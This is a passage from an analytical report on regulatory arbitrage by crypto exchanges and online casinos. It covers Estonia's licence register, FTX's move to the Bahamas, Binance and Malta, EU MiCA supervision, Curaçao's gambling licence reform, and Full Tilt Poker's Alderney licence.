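The figures most likely differ because one counts licences and the other counts firms. Before the 2020 reform, a firm could hold one licence for exchanging crypto and another for storing it. At the end of 2019, 1,234 firms held 2,314 licences. The January 2022 study lists 1,234 "active licenses" at that date, so its figure of 381 for 2021 probably counts firms too. The 381 also seems to exclude firms that had paused their business, while the 489 may include them. The Council of Europe reported 369 valid licences on 2 May 2022, which fits the lower count.

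If that is right, the number of firms in business fell by 74%, from 381 to 100, rather than by 80%. It would also mean that some of the licences firms "gave up" were second licences or belonged to companies that had stopped trading or never started.

The register continued to shrink. The Council of Europe counted 39 providers in May 2025. *Estonia Trends and Developments* (Barabash, Nevzorov and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at around 50. That figure is probably rounded or older, because the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit stopped issuing crypto licences at the end of 2024. By March 2026, Estonia's financial regulator had not granted any of the EU-wide licences that were replacing the national ones.

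### Garantex and zondacrypto

Garantex, a crypto exchange with offices in Moscow, received its Estonian licence in November 2020, eight months after the first reform. Its Tallinn office was a room provided by a law firm. Its annual transactions exceeded €5 billion, according to the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit's *Garantex Europe OÜ lost right to provide virtual currency services* (2022). That is roughly a quarter of what all 253 active firms handled in the year the unit studied.

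Inspectors arrived in December 2021. They found that Garantex had failed to carry out required identity checks on more than 90% of its customers and had systematically failed to report suspicious transactions, and that money linked to crime had passed through it. Garantex surrendered its licence in February 2022, before the unit could revoke it. The United States imposed sanctions on the exchange in April, but it continued to operate, according to Laine and colleagues.

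Garantex shows that the number of careless firms can be a poor measure of harm. If every other licence holder had been scrupulous, only a tiny share of firms would have been careless, but a quarter of the money would still have gone through an exchange that hardly checked its customers. The case provides less evidence about selection and treatment, because the inspection covered only what Garantex did after it was licensed.

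BB Trade Estonia, the company behind the exchange zondacrypto, obtained its licence in October 2020 and still had it four years after the 2022 law. In May 2026 the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit ordered the company to comply with the conditions of its licence and barred it from accepting new customers or money. The company did not respond, and the unit revoked the licence on 29 June. The unit's *The Financial Intelligence Unit revokes the operating licence* (2026) explains that the unit mainly assessed whether a company's documents met the legal requirements and had no mandate to check whether customers' assets were safe or even existed.

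Surviving under the stricter rules is only weak evidence that a firm was careful. The 2022 law required firms to raise capital, hire auditors and produce credible paperwork. An exchange could do all this and still look after its customers' coins badly, and the unit would have had no power to find out.

### Where the firms went

Many firms that left Estonia reappeared in Lithuania, which had more than 800 crypto companies by October 2023. Lithuania's Financial Crime Investigation Service did not license or otherwise authorise them. Each company was supposed to have €125,000 in share capital.

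Laine and colleagues compared the Estonian and Lithuanian registers and found at least 68 Lithuanian crypto companies that shared a brand, company name or internet domain with a firm that had operated in Estonia. One of them, Arbismart, told customers in February 2022 that Estonia had introduced "draconian new regulations" and that Lithuania was more welcoming. Its share capital in Lithuania was €2,500. Payeer, an exchange popular in Russia, documented its capital with a crypto wallet that held exactly the required sum. Public transaction records show that €125,000 left the wallet in the same month.

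The Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit describes a similar departure by Hodltech, one of the largest licence holders, which had a single employee in Estonia. Hodltech gave up its licence on the day of the June 2022 deadline and told the unit that it would continue in a neighbouring country with lower standards. The unit had to drop a penalty case against Hodltech because the company had ceased to exist through a merger.

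The business of supplying nominal staff also moved to Lithuania. An Estonian law firm with links to 11 Lithuanian crypto companies advertised for anti-money-laundering officers who would work between one and 20 hours a month, and suggested the job to students. The firm told one student who called that she didn't need experience.

These examples are clear cases of regulatory arbitrage, but how common they were is uncertain. The 68 companies amount to less than 5% of the more than 1,500 firms that had lost their Estonian licences by then. Many of those firms had never traded and had nothing to move, so the active firms are a better comparison. If all 68 came from the 253 that were active in 2021, about 27% of that group went to Lithuania. The true share could be higher, because the search would have missed any firm that changed both its name and website, or lower, because a sister company isn't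 always a relocation. The payment company Mercuryo, for example, told the reporters that it had opened in Lithuania to expand.

Laine and colleagues concluded that fixing the system in one country changes little. Their figures don't establish this, because they don't show what happened to the great majority of the firms. Some may have shut down, which would be a gain if they were fraudulent and a loss if they were honest.

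### Selection, treatment and the voluntary exits

The evidence on which firms came is better for Estonia than for Curaçao or Anjouan, because Estonia's register lists them all and reporters could obtain it without a leak. Finding out who owned the firms is harder. Arbismart's registered owner in Estonia was a Ukrainian who took occasional roofing jobs and owed money for utilities. Its registered owner in Lithuania said he had never heard of the company.

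There is almost no evidence comparing Estonian licence holders with firms that stayed away. Neither of the unit's studies compares the licence holders with crypto firms licensed elsewhere. The investigation by Laine and colleagues doesn't provide this comparison either, because they looked closely at 291 firms picked partly for warning signs, such as a public fraud alert. They found dozens of serious cases, which proves that the licence attracted some very bad firms but doesn't show how common such firms were among the other licence holders.

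It is also difficult to check whether the firms were careless before they got their licences, since 88% of those licensed in March 2020 had been founded in 2018 or 2019. But the unit's findings about the people behind them do point to selection. Of 34 firms it investigated in 2019, 31 had not started business in Estonia, and in many cases there was already negative information about them, such as a suspicion of fraud. After the 2020 reform allowed it to consider reputation, the unit found that most firms applying for a licence or for changes to one fell short of the legal standard. Some of the people behind them were suspects in criminal cases, and others had lied in their applications. However, some people failed the standard merely because they had been through a bankruptcy, so failing it does not necessarily mean that someone was careless.

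There are also signs that the rules themselves made firms less careful. Before March 2020, 39 exchanges offered one-off transactions to some 36,000 customers under rules that required no identity check below €15,000. Ordinarily honest firms would have had little reason to pay for checks that the law didn't require.

The share of active firms that filed suspicious-transaction reports rose from 6% in 2019 to about 25% in 2021. The departure of firms that filed no reports explains at most part of the rise, because the number of firms that did file also grew, from 16 to 62. Either existing firms started to take the duty more seriously or newer ones did so from the start. The enormous growth in turnover may also have given firms more to report.

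Firms gave up nearly 200 licences after March 2022, which suggests that many holders had valued an Estonian licence only while it was cheap. In terms of the moving rule from the previous section, their saving on compliance (C) had shrunk, and little else kept them in Estonia. But these "voluntary" exits had very different causes. Some firms had never used their licence. Others may have been honest start-ups that could not afford the new capital and audits. Still others left because inspectors had caught them. Of the ten inspections that the unit completed in 2022, five ended with the firm giving up its business. Payeer, too, surrendered its licence only after the unit had sent it a draft revocation decision.

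There is direct evidence of carelessness only for this last group, and the documented cases are few. The revocations don't settle whether firms were careless, because a firm could lose its licence for weak controls or for incomplete paperwork. The unit knows which of the 253 active firms filed reports in 2021 and which of them later left, so it could check whether the firms that filed none left first.

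## Crypto exchanges in the Bahamas and Malta

Estonia licensed hundreds of little-known firms, while the Bahamas and Malta, which together have about a million people, courted some of the largest. FTX, then one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, moved its headquarters to the Bahamas in 2021. Binance, which became the largest, announced in 2018 that it was moving to Malta. Both states advertised new laws written specifically for crypto when most countries had none, so they were promising clear rules at least as much as light ones.

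### A licence in 50 days

The Bahamas passed its Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act in 2020. In *National Address on Behalf of The Government of The Bahamas*, the country's attorney general, Pinder (2022), said the government wanted the act both to gain a share of a new industry and to protect the country's existing financial firms from the risks of unregulated crypto, such as illicit financing.

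The Securities Commission of The Bahamas published a late draft of the law, the *Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Bill, 2020* (2020), for a one-week consultation. The draft required Bahamian companies to register before offering crypto services, even if all their customers lived abroad. The Commission would decide whether applicants were "fit and proper" based on their solvency, qualifications, honesty, governance and reputation. Exchanges also needed adequate systems and controls. One of the Commission's functions was to help crypto businesses innovate and develop, which is similar to the growth duties of the financial regulators in London and Singapore.

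FTX set up a Bahamian company, FTX Digital Markets, on 22 July 2021, and the Commission licensed it 50 days later, on 10 September. Pinder says many months of contact came first. According to ForkLog, FTX Digital Markets was the first company licensed under the new law, so the Commission had no earlier exchange to compare it with.

The licence covered one company in a group of more than 100. Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried had also started, was not regulated in the Bahamas. Blockworks' *FTX to Establish 'Substantial Presence' in the Bahamas* reported at the time that the first chief executive of FTX Digital, Ryan Salame, had been a head of trading at Alameda, so the link between the two was public. FTX's customers had no contract with the licensed company until May 2022, when FTX added it to the terms of service.

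### Why FTX left Hong Kong

FTX had run its main exchange from Hong Kong since 2019. When it announced its licence in the Bahamas, FTX (2021) said the country's new law would let it expand "in a compliant manner". Bankman-Fried also complained publicly about Hong Kong's long quarantines for travellers.

Hong Kong was meanwhile planning to require crypto exchanges to hold licences and serve only professional investors. An individual would need a portfolio of about $1 million to qualify. FTX Digital Markets may have had more than 2.4 million customers, of which only 10,500 were institutions, according to the *First Interim Report and Accounts of the Provisional Liquidators* (2023). An exchange like this would have lost most of its customers under the Hong Kong plan.

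After FTX collapsed, many people assumed it had gone to the Bahamas to avoid scrutiny. Pinder called this ignorant and pointed out that plenty of countries had no crypto law at all. FTX's main exchange had been unlicensed and unsupervised in Hong Kong, so the move brought it under supervision. But a firm may want to say it is regulated without wanting a regulator to look closely, as many of Estonia's licence holders did.

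A careful exchange with the same customers as FTX would have saved about as much by avoiding Hong Kong's planned restrictions (C in the moving rule) and gained as much from moving to a country without an income tax (T). The move by itself is therefore weak evidence that FTX was careless.

FTX would have met almost any requirement that firms have a substantial local presence. It moved 38 employees to the Bahamas, and FTX Digital had 83 employees before it collapsed. FTX also apparently provided about $256 million for homes and offices there. The liquidators found little separation between customers' money and the company's own, so customers' money may have paid for some of this local presence.

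### What the regulator found, and when

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published a leaked balance sheet from Alameda. A large part of Alameda's assets was FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued, and Alameda owed the FTX group a lot of money. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their funds. The Securities Commission sent FTX Digital urgent questions and got slow answers. Salame then called to say the exchange was sending customers' money to Alameda. On 10 November the Commission suspended FTX Digital's licence and asked a court to put the company into liquidation. Two days later it ordered the transfer of FTX Digital's crypto to a wallet under its own control (Securities Commission of The Bahamas, 2022).

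The law gave the Commission useful emergency powers, and Pinder argued that no other country could have acted so fast. But the Commission used those powers 14 months after it had licensed FTX Digital, and only after a press leak and a call from an insider. Its *Register of Digital Asset Businesses* (2022) for 12 November lists the company's compliance officer post as "vacant". The vacancy may mean little, because many foreign employees fled the country during the collapse.

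The liquidators found about $219.5 million in FTX Digital's bank accounts. About $137 million of this was labelled as customers' money, but the company had mixed its funds so thoroughly that the label might be unreliable. The liquidators also found transfers of $5.6 billion to FTX's parent company in Antigua and $2.1 billion to Alameda from accounts meant to hold customers' money, though they cautioned that these could include legitimate withdrawals. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas later claimed penalties from FTX Digital for breaching both the crypto law and the law on reporting financial transactions, according to its *Supreme Court approves Subordination Agreement between JOLs and SCB* (2025). By then a new act, in force since July 2024, had replaced the 2020 law.

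### FTX before the move

The bankruptcy and the criminal trial produced evidence of how FTX behaved before it moved. Such evidence is missing for most of Estonia's firms. John Ray, who took over as chief executive to manage the bankruptcy, published a report on FTX's controls in April 2023. As Daniel (2023) recounted in Fortune, it describes executives who laughed about losing track of millions of dollars and a culture that punished people who raised problems. CryptoPotato highlighted a passage about Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, who changed the exchange's software so that Alameda could withdraw unlimited amounts.

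Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX with Bankman-Fried, testified at the trial that Alameda received this privilege in July 2019, about two months after the exchange opened. That same day, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was just like everyone else's. Wang also recalled that within about a year Alameda had withdrawn about $200 million more than it had deposited. FTX had earned only about $150 million by then, so the rest must have come from customers. In November 2023 a jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

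FTX was therefore misusing its customers' money two years before it moved to the Bahamas, so it is a clear case of a careless firm accepting a government's offer. But it is only one firm, and the most notorious in its industry. Neither the Commission nor the professional investors who valued FTX at $32 billion could tell it from a careful exchange.

The misuse became much worse after FTX moved to the Bahamas. When crypto prices crashed in 2022 and lenders wanted their money back, Alameda repaid them with billions of dollars that belonged to FTX's customers. Being in the Bahamas may have contributed to this, but there is no good evidence that it did. FTX would have faced the same pressure from the crash in Hong Kong, and the software that let Alameda take the money was in place before the move.

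### One group under several sets of rules

FTX also owned exchanges in countries with stricter rules, and what happened to their customers is better evidence of what rules can do.

Customers of the main exchange, FTX.com, lost access to their accounts in November 2022, when about $8 billion was missing. The bankruptcy plan later promised most of them about 119% of the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX filed. Crypto prices had risen sharply since then. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim worth about $16,900 and was entitled to roughly $20,000, but a bitcoin cost about $95,000 when the first payments went out in February 2025.

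Customers of FTX Japan got their actual coins and cash back. Withdrawals resumed in February 2023, about three months after the collapse, even though FTX Japan was part of the American bankruptcy. After two huge thefts from exchanges in Tokyo, Japan had required exchanges to place customers' cash in a trust and keep at least 95% of customers' coins in offline wallets. For the remaining 5%, an exchange must set aside the same amount of its own coins. An outside accountant checks every year that customers' assets are kept separate from the exchange's. FTX Japan's lawyers concluded that under these rules the assets belonged to the customers and were not available to the group's other creditors.

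LedgerX, an American exchange for crypto derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of a cryptocurrency), fared similarly. The federal derivatives regulator required it to keep customers' funds separate from its own. LedgerX stayed solvent and was not part of the bankruptcy, its customers' money was intact, and another exchange operator bought it in 2023.

Being based in the United States did not by itself protect customers, however. FTX US, the group's ordinary exchange for American customers, operated mainly under state licences designed for money transfer companies. It went bankrupt with the rest of the group, its customers could not withdraw their funds, and Ray's team found a shortfall there too, although a far smaller one than at FTX.com.

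FTX.com had also promised its customers that their coins remained theirs, but a change to its software was enough to break that promise. In Japan, the exchange needed an outside trustee for the cash, offline storage for the coins and an annual check by an accountant, so breaking the promise there would have required other people to help or fail to notice.

Because the same people owned all these businesses, the comparison is evidence of how rules affect owners' behaviour, not of which owners a jurisdiction attracts. These owners took customers' money under some rules but did not or could not under others. Testing whether lenient jurisdictions attract worse owners than strict ones would require comparing many owners who chose different places. FTX needed a Japanese licence to serve people in Japan wherever it had its headquarters, so it did not choose Japan for its strictness.

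Even as a measure of treatment, the comparison is flawed, because FTX had bought both of the businesses that protected their customers, LedgerX in October 2021 and the Japanese exchange in April 2022. Both came with their own staff, systems and licences, so some of their care may have predated FTX's ownership. FTX also had only seven months to weaken the Japanese exchange's safeguards.

### Malta and the exchange that never got a licence

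Malta's parliament passed the Virtual Financial Assets Act in July 2018, and the law took effect that November. Applicants had to approach the regulator, the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), through a registered agent. They typically hired a law or accounting firm for this role, and the agent had to vet them and vouch for them. An exchange also needed €730,000 in capital, far more than Estonia required at the time.

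Binance announced its move to Malta in March 2018, when Japan's regulator was warning it for serving Japanese residents without a licence. Malta's prime minister, Joseph Muscat, welcomed the company on Twitter. The press often called Binance a Maltese exchange after that, and many people believed that Malta regulated it, according to Cryptonary (2020).

On 21 February 2020, the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) announced in its *Public Statement* (2020) that Binance was not authorised to operate in crypto and was not subject to the authority's oversight. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, replied that the exchange was "not headquartered or operated in Malta" and never had been, as The Block reported in *Binance is 'not authorised' to operate in Malta* (2020). The MFSA repeated its warning in July 2021, after complaints about unlicensed firms increased and regulators elsewhere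 issued their own warnings, according to Malta Business Weekly's *MFSA warning to the public regarding Binance*.

For two years, Binance had part of the value of a strict licence (R) just by making an announcement, because customers didn't check it.

Binance was careless by at least one measure. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to failing to maintain effective controls against money laundering, among other crimes, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. The offences dated back to 2017, so Malta's offer, like that of the Bahamas, appealed to an exchange that was already breaking rules elsewhere. Unlike the Bahamas, Malta never licensed the exchange it attracted. Its strict law may be the reason, but Zhao also disliked the idea that a company must have offices and a headquarters, and Binance might have stayed away from any licensing regime.

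Many lesser-known firms didn't complete the process either. The law gave existing businesses a one-year grace period, which about 180 used. According to press reports in April 2020, about 70% of them had not gone on to apply for a licence. Malta never had many licensed crypto firms under this law, and had fewer than 20 by the time EU rules replaced it. As with the firms that left Estonia, the dropouts were probably not all careless.

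### One licence for 27 countries

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has covered crypto exchanges since 30 December 2024, although existing firms could continue under national rules for up to 18 months. An exchange needs a registered office in a member state, management in the EU and minimum capital. It must keep customers' coins separate from its own and may not use them for its own trades. A licence from one member state's authority lets the exchange serve all the others, as CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026) explains.

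MiCA's written rules are the same in every member state, so a lenient authority is one that checks applicants less thoroughly. In an invented example, 26 authorities each catch nine out of ten careless applicants, while the 27th catches only half. MiCA's passport lets a firm authorised in one member state serve all of them, so every careless firm can apply to the 27th authority, and the half it misses gain access to the whole EU instead of just one country. Doubling the staff of the other 26 authorities would not change this result.

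Careful firms may also choose the 27th authority, because a passport gives every national licence the same legal value. This is close to the case in the moving rule where R is zero and both firms move. An authority can therefore be popular without attracting a careless group of firms. Malta has attractions for any exchange, including English as an official language and a regulator that had worked on crypto since 2018.

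### The review of a Maltese authorisation

Malta began granting MiCA licences quickly. According to CoinGeek, in June 2025 Reuters quoted a senior regulatory official who wondered how a small country with fewer staff than its larger neighbours could properly examine so many firms while approving them so fast.

On 10 July 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, published a review of how Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, authorised and supervised one unnamed crypto firm. The review committee had staff from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and national regulators. According to BusinessNow.mt, the MFSA fully met expectations for its staff and resources and largely met them for its supervision, but only partially met them for its authorisation process.

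The committee praised the MFSA's expertise and its contact with the industry, but found that several "material issues" were still unresolved when the MFSA approved the firm. It concluded that the process "should have been more thorough" and should have taken longer.

The official quoted by Reuters seems to have been right about the speed but wrong about the cause. Malta had enough qualified people but still approved the firm too early, when the MFSA could have waited for answers on the open issues. If those people already knew about the issues, Malta's problem, like Curaçao's, was not a lack of information.

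In its reply, the MFSA (2025) welcomed the review and emphasised that Malta was "largely meeting expectations" overall. It attributed the speed of its approvals to seven years of experience with a national law similar to MiCA. It also listed more than 200 inspections, 134 enforcement actions and €926,485 in penalties from its annual report, but these figures seem to cover all the financial firms it supervises. The MFSA promised to adopt the recommendations but did not mention the unresolved issues.

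The review covers one approval and does not compare Malta with any other authority, so it cannot show that Malta was the most lenient in the EU. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, ESMA also asked every national authority to look harder at parts of an application including fast growth, conflicts of interest, dependence on other companies in the same group and the promotion of unregulated products. A regulator that had closely examined conflicts of interest and links within the group might have asked FTX about Alameda.

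### Who should supervise the largest exchanges

On 4 December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the supervision of crypto firms from national authorities to ESMA, according to Arendt's *Market Integration Package*. A Council of the EU paper (2026) confirms that the proposal covers all crypto firms. The change would stop firms from gaining an advantage by choosing a quick or forgiving authority.

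Most governments objected, and at a meeting of finance ministers in May 2026 a broad majority wanted to hand over only "significant" crypto firms to ESMA. The ministers agreed a position along these lines on 9 October. The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026) reports that only the most significant cross-border firms would move to ESMA immediately. *EU Friday*, a Brussels consultancy's newsletter, gives an estimate of ten to fifteen such firms (Mulder, 2026). National authorities would also be able to pause most decisions ESMA's new executive board made about them.

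The European Central Bank prefers the Commission's version. In its financial stability review of 18 November 2026, it called for ESMA to authorise, monitor and sanction all crypto firms, with tougher requirements for the significant ones. Nothing has changed yet, because the European Parliament must agree its own position before it can negotiate with the governments. Its members have tabled more than 1,900 amendments, according to PwC Legal.

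Under the governments' version, much depends on how "significant" is defined. MiCA currently applies the term to firms that average at least 15 million active users in the EU over a year. The European Central Bank considers this too crude and wants to add measures such as trading volume, cross-border business and the activities of the whole group. For example, FTX ran the world's third-largest exchange by trading volume before it failed (though some exchanges inflate this figure with fake trades). But if FTX Digital had about 2.4 million customers, as the liquidators believed, it would have fallen far below the threshold even if all of them had lived in the EU.

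## Remote gambling licences in Curaçao and Britain

In the Bahamas and Malta, public officials decided which crypto exchanges to license. In Curaçao, a handful of private companies decided which online casinos to license for nearly three decades, until a new law took effect in December 2024. Britain, where many of the gamblers live, relied on foreign regulators until 2014, when it began to require its own licence.

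### Licences for resale

Curaçao created its offshore gambling licence in 1993 and issued the first two in 1996, to Cyberluck and Antillephone. By 2023 five companies held these "master licences". The finance minister at the time explained in Curaçao Chronicle's *Silvania* (2023) that one used its licence for its own betting business and the other four sold sub-licences to casinos and bookmakers. He complained that hundreds of operators paid only the master licensees, who passed little of the money on to the island.

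A master licence cost 10,000 guilders (about €4,300) a month for the first two years, after which the holder negotiated the fee, according to the law firm CCLEX's guide *Curaçao Gaming*. Master licensees charged €6,000 to €12,000 a year for a sub-licence, according to Curacao Web Hosting's *The new Curacao Gambling Licence*. At those prices, a master licensee with 100 clients would have taken in at least €600,000 a year and paid the state about €52,000. Actual earnings may have been lower. Curaçao's Social Economic Council estimated in 2021 that the master licensees would lose 120,000 guilders (about €58,000) a month if the system ended, according to Altaner, who covered the reform for the trade publication VIXIO GamblingCompliance.

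The state's fee didn't depend on how many operators a master licensee took on or how those operators behaved. Trust offices, which supply foreign companies with a local address and a director, also earned more when they had more clients. A master licensee that turned away a dubious applicant lost thousands of euros a year and gained almost nothing, because the applicant could try one of the three others, and any scandal would damage Curaçao's name for all four.

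In October 2006 the United States banned offshore internet gambling, and American banks threatened to stop dealing with Curaçao banks that handled the money. Two licence holders, Intertrust and Millionaire's Club, then left the business, according to Knipselkrant Curaçao's *None of Curaçao's master license holders has a valid license*. The others moved to payment companies that hid players' identities from the banks. So the companies that kept selling licences were the ones most willing to operate without bank scrutiny.

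The government had a chance to stop the resale in September 2013, when it renewed Antillephone's licence on terms that prohibited handing it to third parties. Two months later it replaced those terms with a version that omitted the prohibition.

Master licensees also did not have to pay when their clients cheated. A Turkish player won 620,000 lira (about $17,500) at Bahsine, a casino with a Cyberluck sub-licence, which closed his account when he tried to withdraw the money. A lower court found that Cyberluck was not responsible. The appeal court disagreed in March 2023 because a master licensee has a special duty to make sure that its clients pay, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Master license holder Cyberluck is indeed liable* (2023). Curaçao Chronicle's *Supreme Court dismisses Cyberluck's appeal* (2024) reported that the Dutch Supreme Court, which hears final appeals from Curaçao, rejected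 Cyberluck's appeal in August 2024. Cyberluck later declared bankruptcy. Liability might have given master licensees a good reason to refuse bad applicants, but the courts established it only as the system was about to end.

### Unpaid winnings and unchecked players

Court cases like Bahsine's prove that some operators cheated, but not how many. Courts have also sided with casinos. In August 2026 the appeal court rejected a claim brought for a Belgian player who had broken a rule against multiple accounts, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Appeals Court Sides With Online Casino in €65,000 Gambling Dispute* (2026).

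Casino Guru, a casino guide that mediates disputes, received 2,316 complaints about Curaçao-licensed casinos in a year, more than a third of its caseload, according to Menary and Kunti's report for Play the Game, *The island that licenses illegal betting around the world* (2026). The casinos ignored 19% of these complaints, but Casino Guru says more than 80% are eventually resolved.

Curaçao's casinos account for a third of all complaints, but the island also has a very large share of the casinos. In 2021 it had about 40% of the world's unregulated gambling sites, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Follow The Money* (2021). If its share is still similar, Curaçao's casinos may attract no more complaints per casino than other offshore casinos do. They could still be much worse than casinos licensed by the player's own country.

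A criminal investigation gives more direct evidence of how careful the operators were. After media reports and complaints from a victims' foundation, police investigated 17 gambling websites and found that players could open accounts and deposit money without proving who they were, although the law required the casinos to check. The Public Prosecutor's Office reports in *Public Prosecutor reaches settlement with online casinos* that twelve companies accepted a settlement without admitting guilt. Eleven of them paid 22,500 guilders (about $12,600) per casino, and prosecutors summoned the twelfth to court for not paying. This was the first time anyone had held Curaçao's online casinos to account under this law. Because the police chose these sites in response to complaints, the findings are weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

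The fines were tiny compared with the turnover such businesses can have. Rabidi, a Curaçao company that ran casinos without a German licence, turned over €343 million in 2022. In 2023 German judges ordered it to repay a player's losses, but two years later he was still waiting for his money. Investigate Europe's *Soft2bet* reports that Rabidi went bankrupt after a number of similar lawsuits, and that its assets had already been moved elsewhere.

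International evaluators visited Curaçao in June 2024, before the new law. They rated online gambling among the sectors most at risk of money laundering and found that the regulator had carried out few inspections and issued no administrative fines in the period they examined, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *CFATF Warned Curaçao’s Online Gaming Supervision Was Not Yet Operational* (2026).

The strongest evidence that leniency attracted a particular kind of operator comes from gambling sales into countries that prohibit such sales. According to Altaner, hundreds of Curaçao's sub-licensees were on official blacklists in Poland, Sweden, Greece and elsewhere by 2021. In October 2024 the Dutch gambling regulator found that BlockDance, the company behind the casino BC.Game, was offering gambling in the Netherlands without a licence (Kansspelautoriteit 2024). Betfa, a Curaçao-licensed bookmaker,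 accepts only customers with an Iranian phone number, although Iran punishes gambling with lashes.

In 2024 Swedish radio secretly recorded a conversation in which a reporter posing as a casino founder asked Aideen Shortt, a consultant on Curaçao's new gambling law, why everyone recommended Curaçao for serving Swedes without a Swedish licence. She answered that Curaçao did not restrict where its licensees did business, and agreed that it made "lower demands" than Sweden on responsible gambling and money laundering. Shortt has said that the broadcaster gave her no right of reply, which it disputes.

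An operator that is licensed wherever its players live has little use for a Curaçao licence, so the companies that get one are mostly those that already wanted to sell where they have no permission. This does not mean they are careless with players' money, since a casino can break Swedish law and still pay its winners promptly.

### The Dutch conditions and the new law

The Netherlands had urged Curaçao to reform for years and gained leverage in 2020, when the pandemic stopped tourism and the island needed loans. Curaçao accepted a set of conditions, which cleared the way for 105 million guilders of support for the second half of that year, according to a Dutch parliamentary paper. The agreement on gambling required an independent regulator that could revoke licences, measures to make operators obey the laws of the countries they targeted, and proper collection of taxes and fees.

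Curaçao missed two deadlines in 2021. The forecast for its first draft law was 115 million guilders of tax income in the first year, a figure that the Social Economic Council called "a shot in the dark". The final law passed by 13 votes to 6 in December 2024, according to Mondaq, a website for legal articles. It did not tax gambling revenue and brought in about 40 million guilders in its first year.

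The States of Curaçao's *Landsverordening op de kansspelen* abolished sub-licences, so every operator now needs its own licence from the Curaçao Gaming Authority. According to the law's explanatory memorandum, the authority must refuse an applicant if it doesn't know enough about the owners or if their money has no legitimate origin. A licence costs €47,450 a year, at least four times the old price of a sub-licence. Operators must also give players access to an independent body that handles disputes.

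The Curaçao Gaming Authority had granted 604 provisional licences by 17 December 2025, 551 to operators and 53 to suppliers, according to its *1 Year of the LOK* (2025). It had rejected 139 applications, about 19% of those it had decided. Only 37 companies had applied under the new system.

A week later, on the law's first anniversary, the authority issued 163 licences with no expiry date. These made up most of the 207 such licences on its register in September 2026, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *163 Curaçao Gaming Licences Became ‘Indefinite’ on Same Day*. The authority may have finished its checks earlier and waited for the date. But of the 665 entries on the register, 281 were still under assessment, and almost all of those had passed their printed expiry date, as Curaçao Chronicle's *42% of Curaçao Online Gaming Licences Remain ‘Under Assessment’* reported. (Casino Aurum, a website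 that earns commissions from some of these casinos, compiled the figures from the public register.)

The leaked files show that the authority's assessors doubted the declared ownership of the companies behind Stake and 1xBet, two of the largest brands, but both companies got licences (Tupikova, 2026, *Curaçao Licensed the Companies Behind Stake and 1xBet With Ownership Questions Unanswered*). Some declared owners of other companies seemed too poor to own a casino. The authority sometimes made approval conditional on further information that it never received. Curaçao Chronicle reported that the authority told Follow the Money it had chosen to phase in the new requirements rather than end a company's business whenever a question came up. That approach is reasonable for a missing form, but unknown ownership is one of the few grounds on which the law requires the authority to refuse a licence.

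The government also postponed the substance requirement after the industry raised concerns, and operators won't need local staff until April 2027 at the earliest, according to the Curaçao Gaming Authority's *Postponement of Local Substance Requirement under LOK* (2026).

The reform moved the old incentive to a public regulator instead of removing it. The regulator receives €22,960 of the annual fee for each licence, almost half the total, so it loses income whenever it refuses one. Many good regulators are also funded by fees, but they usually answer to a government whose voters are among the players. Curaçao's regulator also has fewer than 30 staff for more than 600 licences, according to Menary and Kunti's sources, whereas Malta's has about 170 for just over 300.

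### How many operators moved to Anjouan?

Law firms and journalists describe an exodus from Curaçao to Anjouan, but nobody seems to have counted the operators that moved. Drapii, whose firm sells Anjouan licences, writes in *Curacao Gambling Regulation Overhaul* that "price-sensitive operators" are looking at Anjouan, but gives no numbers.

The available figures give a rough upper limit on how many operators left Curaçao for Anjouan. Curaçao had "more than 1,000" operators before the reform, according to the law's memorandum, and the authority later decided 743 applications. If each operator needed one application, about 260 never completed one. The authority rejected another 139. By September 2026, 50 more licensees had given up their licences and the authority had revoked or refused to extend 32, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *CGA Records Operator-Requested and Regulatory Revocations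 in Separate Gaming Registers*. If all of these roughly 480 operators had gone to Anjouan, they would account for about a third of the 1,500 licence holders there in October 2026. The rest would have to be new companies, arrivals from elsewhere, or operators that kept their Curaçao licence and bought a second one.

The 260 is the weakest part of this estimate, because one company can run many casinos. A note published with Altaner's article cites a count of only 350 companies behind the 1,000 operators. By that count, Curaçao has more licensed companies now than before the reform. Without the 260, the ceiling falls to 221 operators, about 15% of Anjouan's total.

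Price probably explains many of the moves that did happen. Anjouan charges about €17,800 a year, so an operator saves roughly €30,000 by switching. That is a lot for a small start-up, honest or not, but almost nothing for a company the size of Rabidi.

Complaint figures give no sign that the reform drove out the least careful firms first. The five operators with the most complaints at the mediation service AskGamblers in 2025 all had Curaçao licences. This ranking is a poor measure of care, however, because large operators receive more complaints.

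### Full Tilt Poker and its Alderney licence

Alderney, a Channel Island with about 2,000 people, had a much better reputation than Curaçao. It vetted applicants itself, and Britain had approved it as a licensing jurisdiction. One of its licensees was Full Tilt Poker, then the second-largest poker site in the world.

On 15 April 2011 American prosecutors charged the people behind Full Tilt and its larger rival PokerStars with bank fraud and illegal gambling. When players tried to withdraw their money, PokerStars soon repaid its American customers, but Full Tilt could not. According to a later complaint by the US Department of Justice, Full Tilt owed its players about $390 million at the end of March and had about $60 million in the bank. It had paid its owners and directors about $444 million since 2007. When its payment companies could no longer collect deposits from American players, Full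 Tilt had still credited the players' accounts with about $130 million that it never collected.

Alderney's regulator suspended Full Tilt's licences on 29 June, ten weeks after the charges, and revoked them in September. It found that the company had misled it by listing money as available after American authorities had seized it. The regulator had relied on what the company told it about its finances and, like the Bahamas with FTX, discovered the shortfall only after events elsewhere had exposed it.

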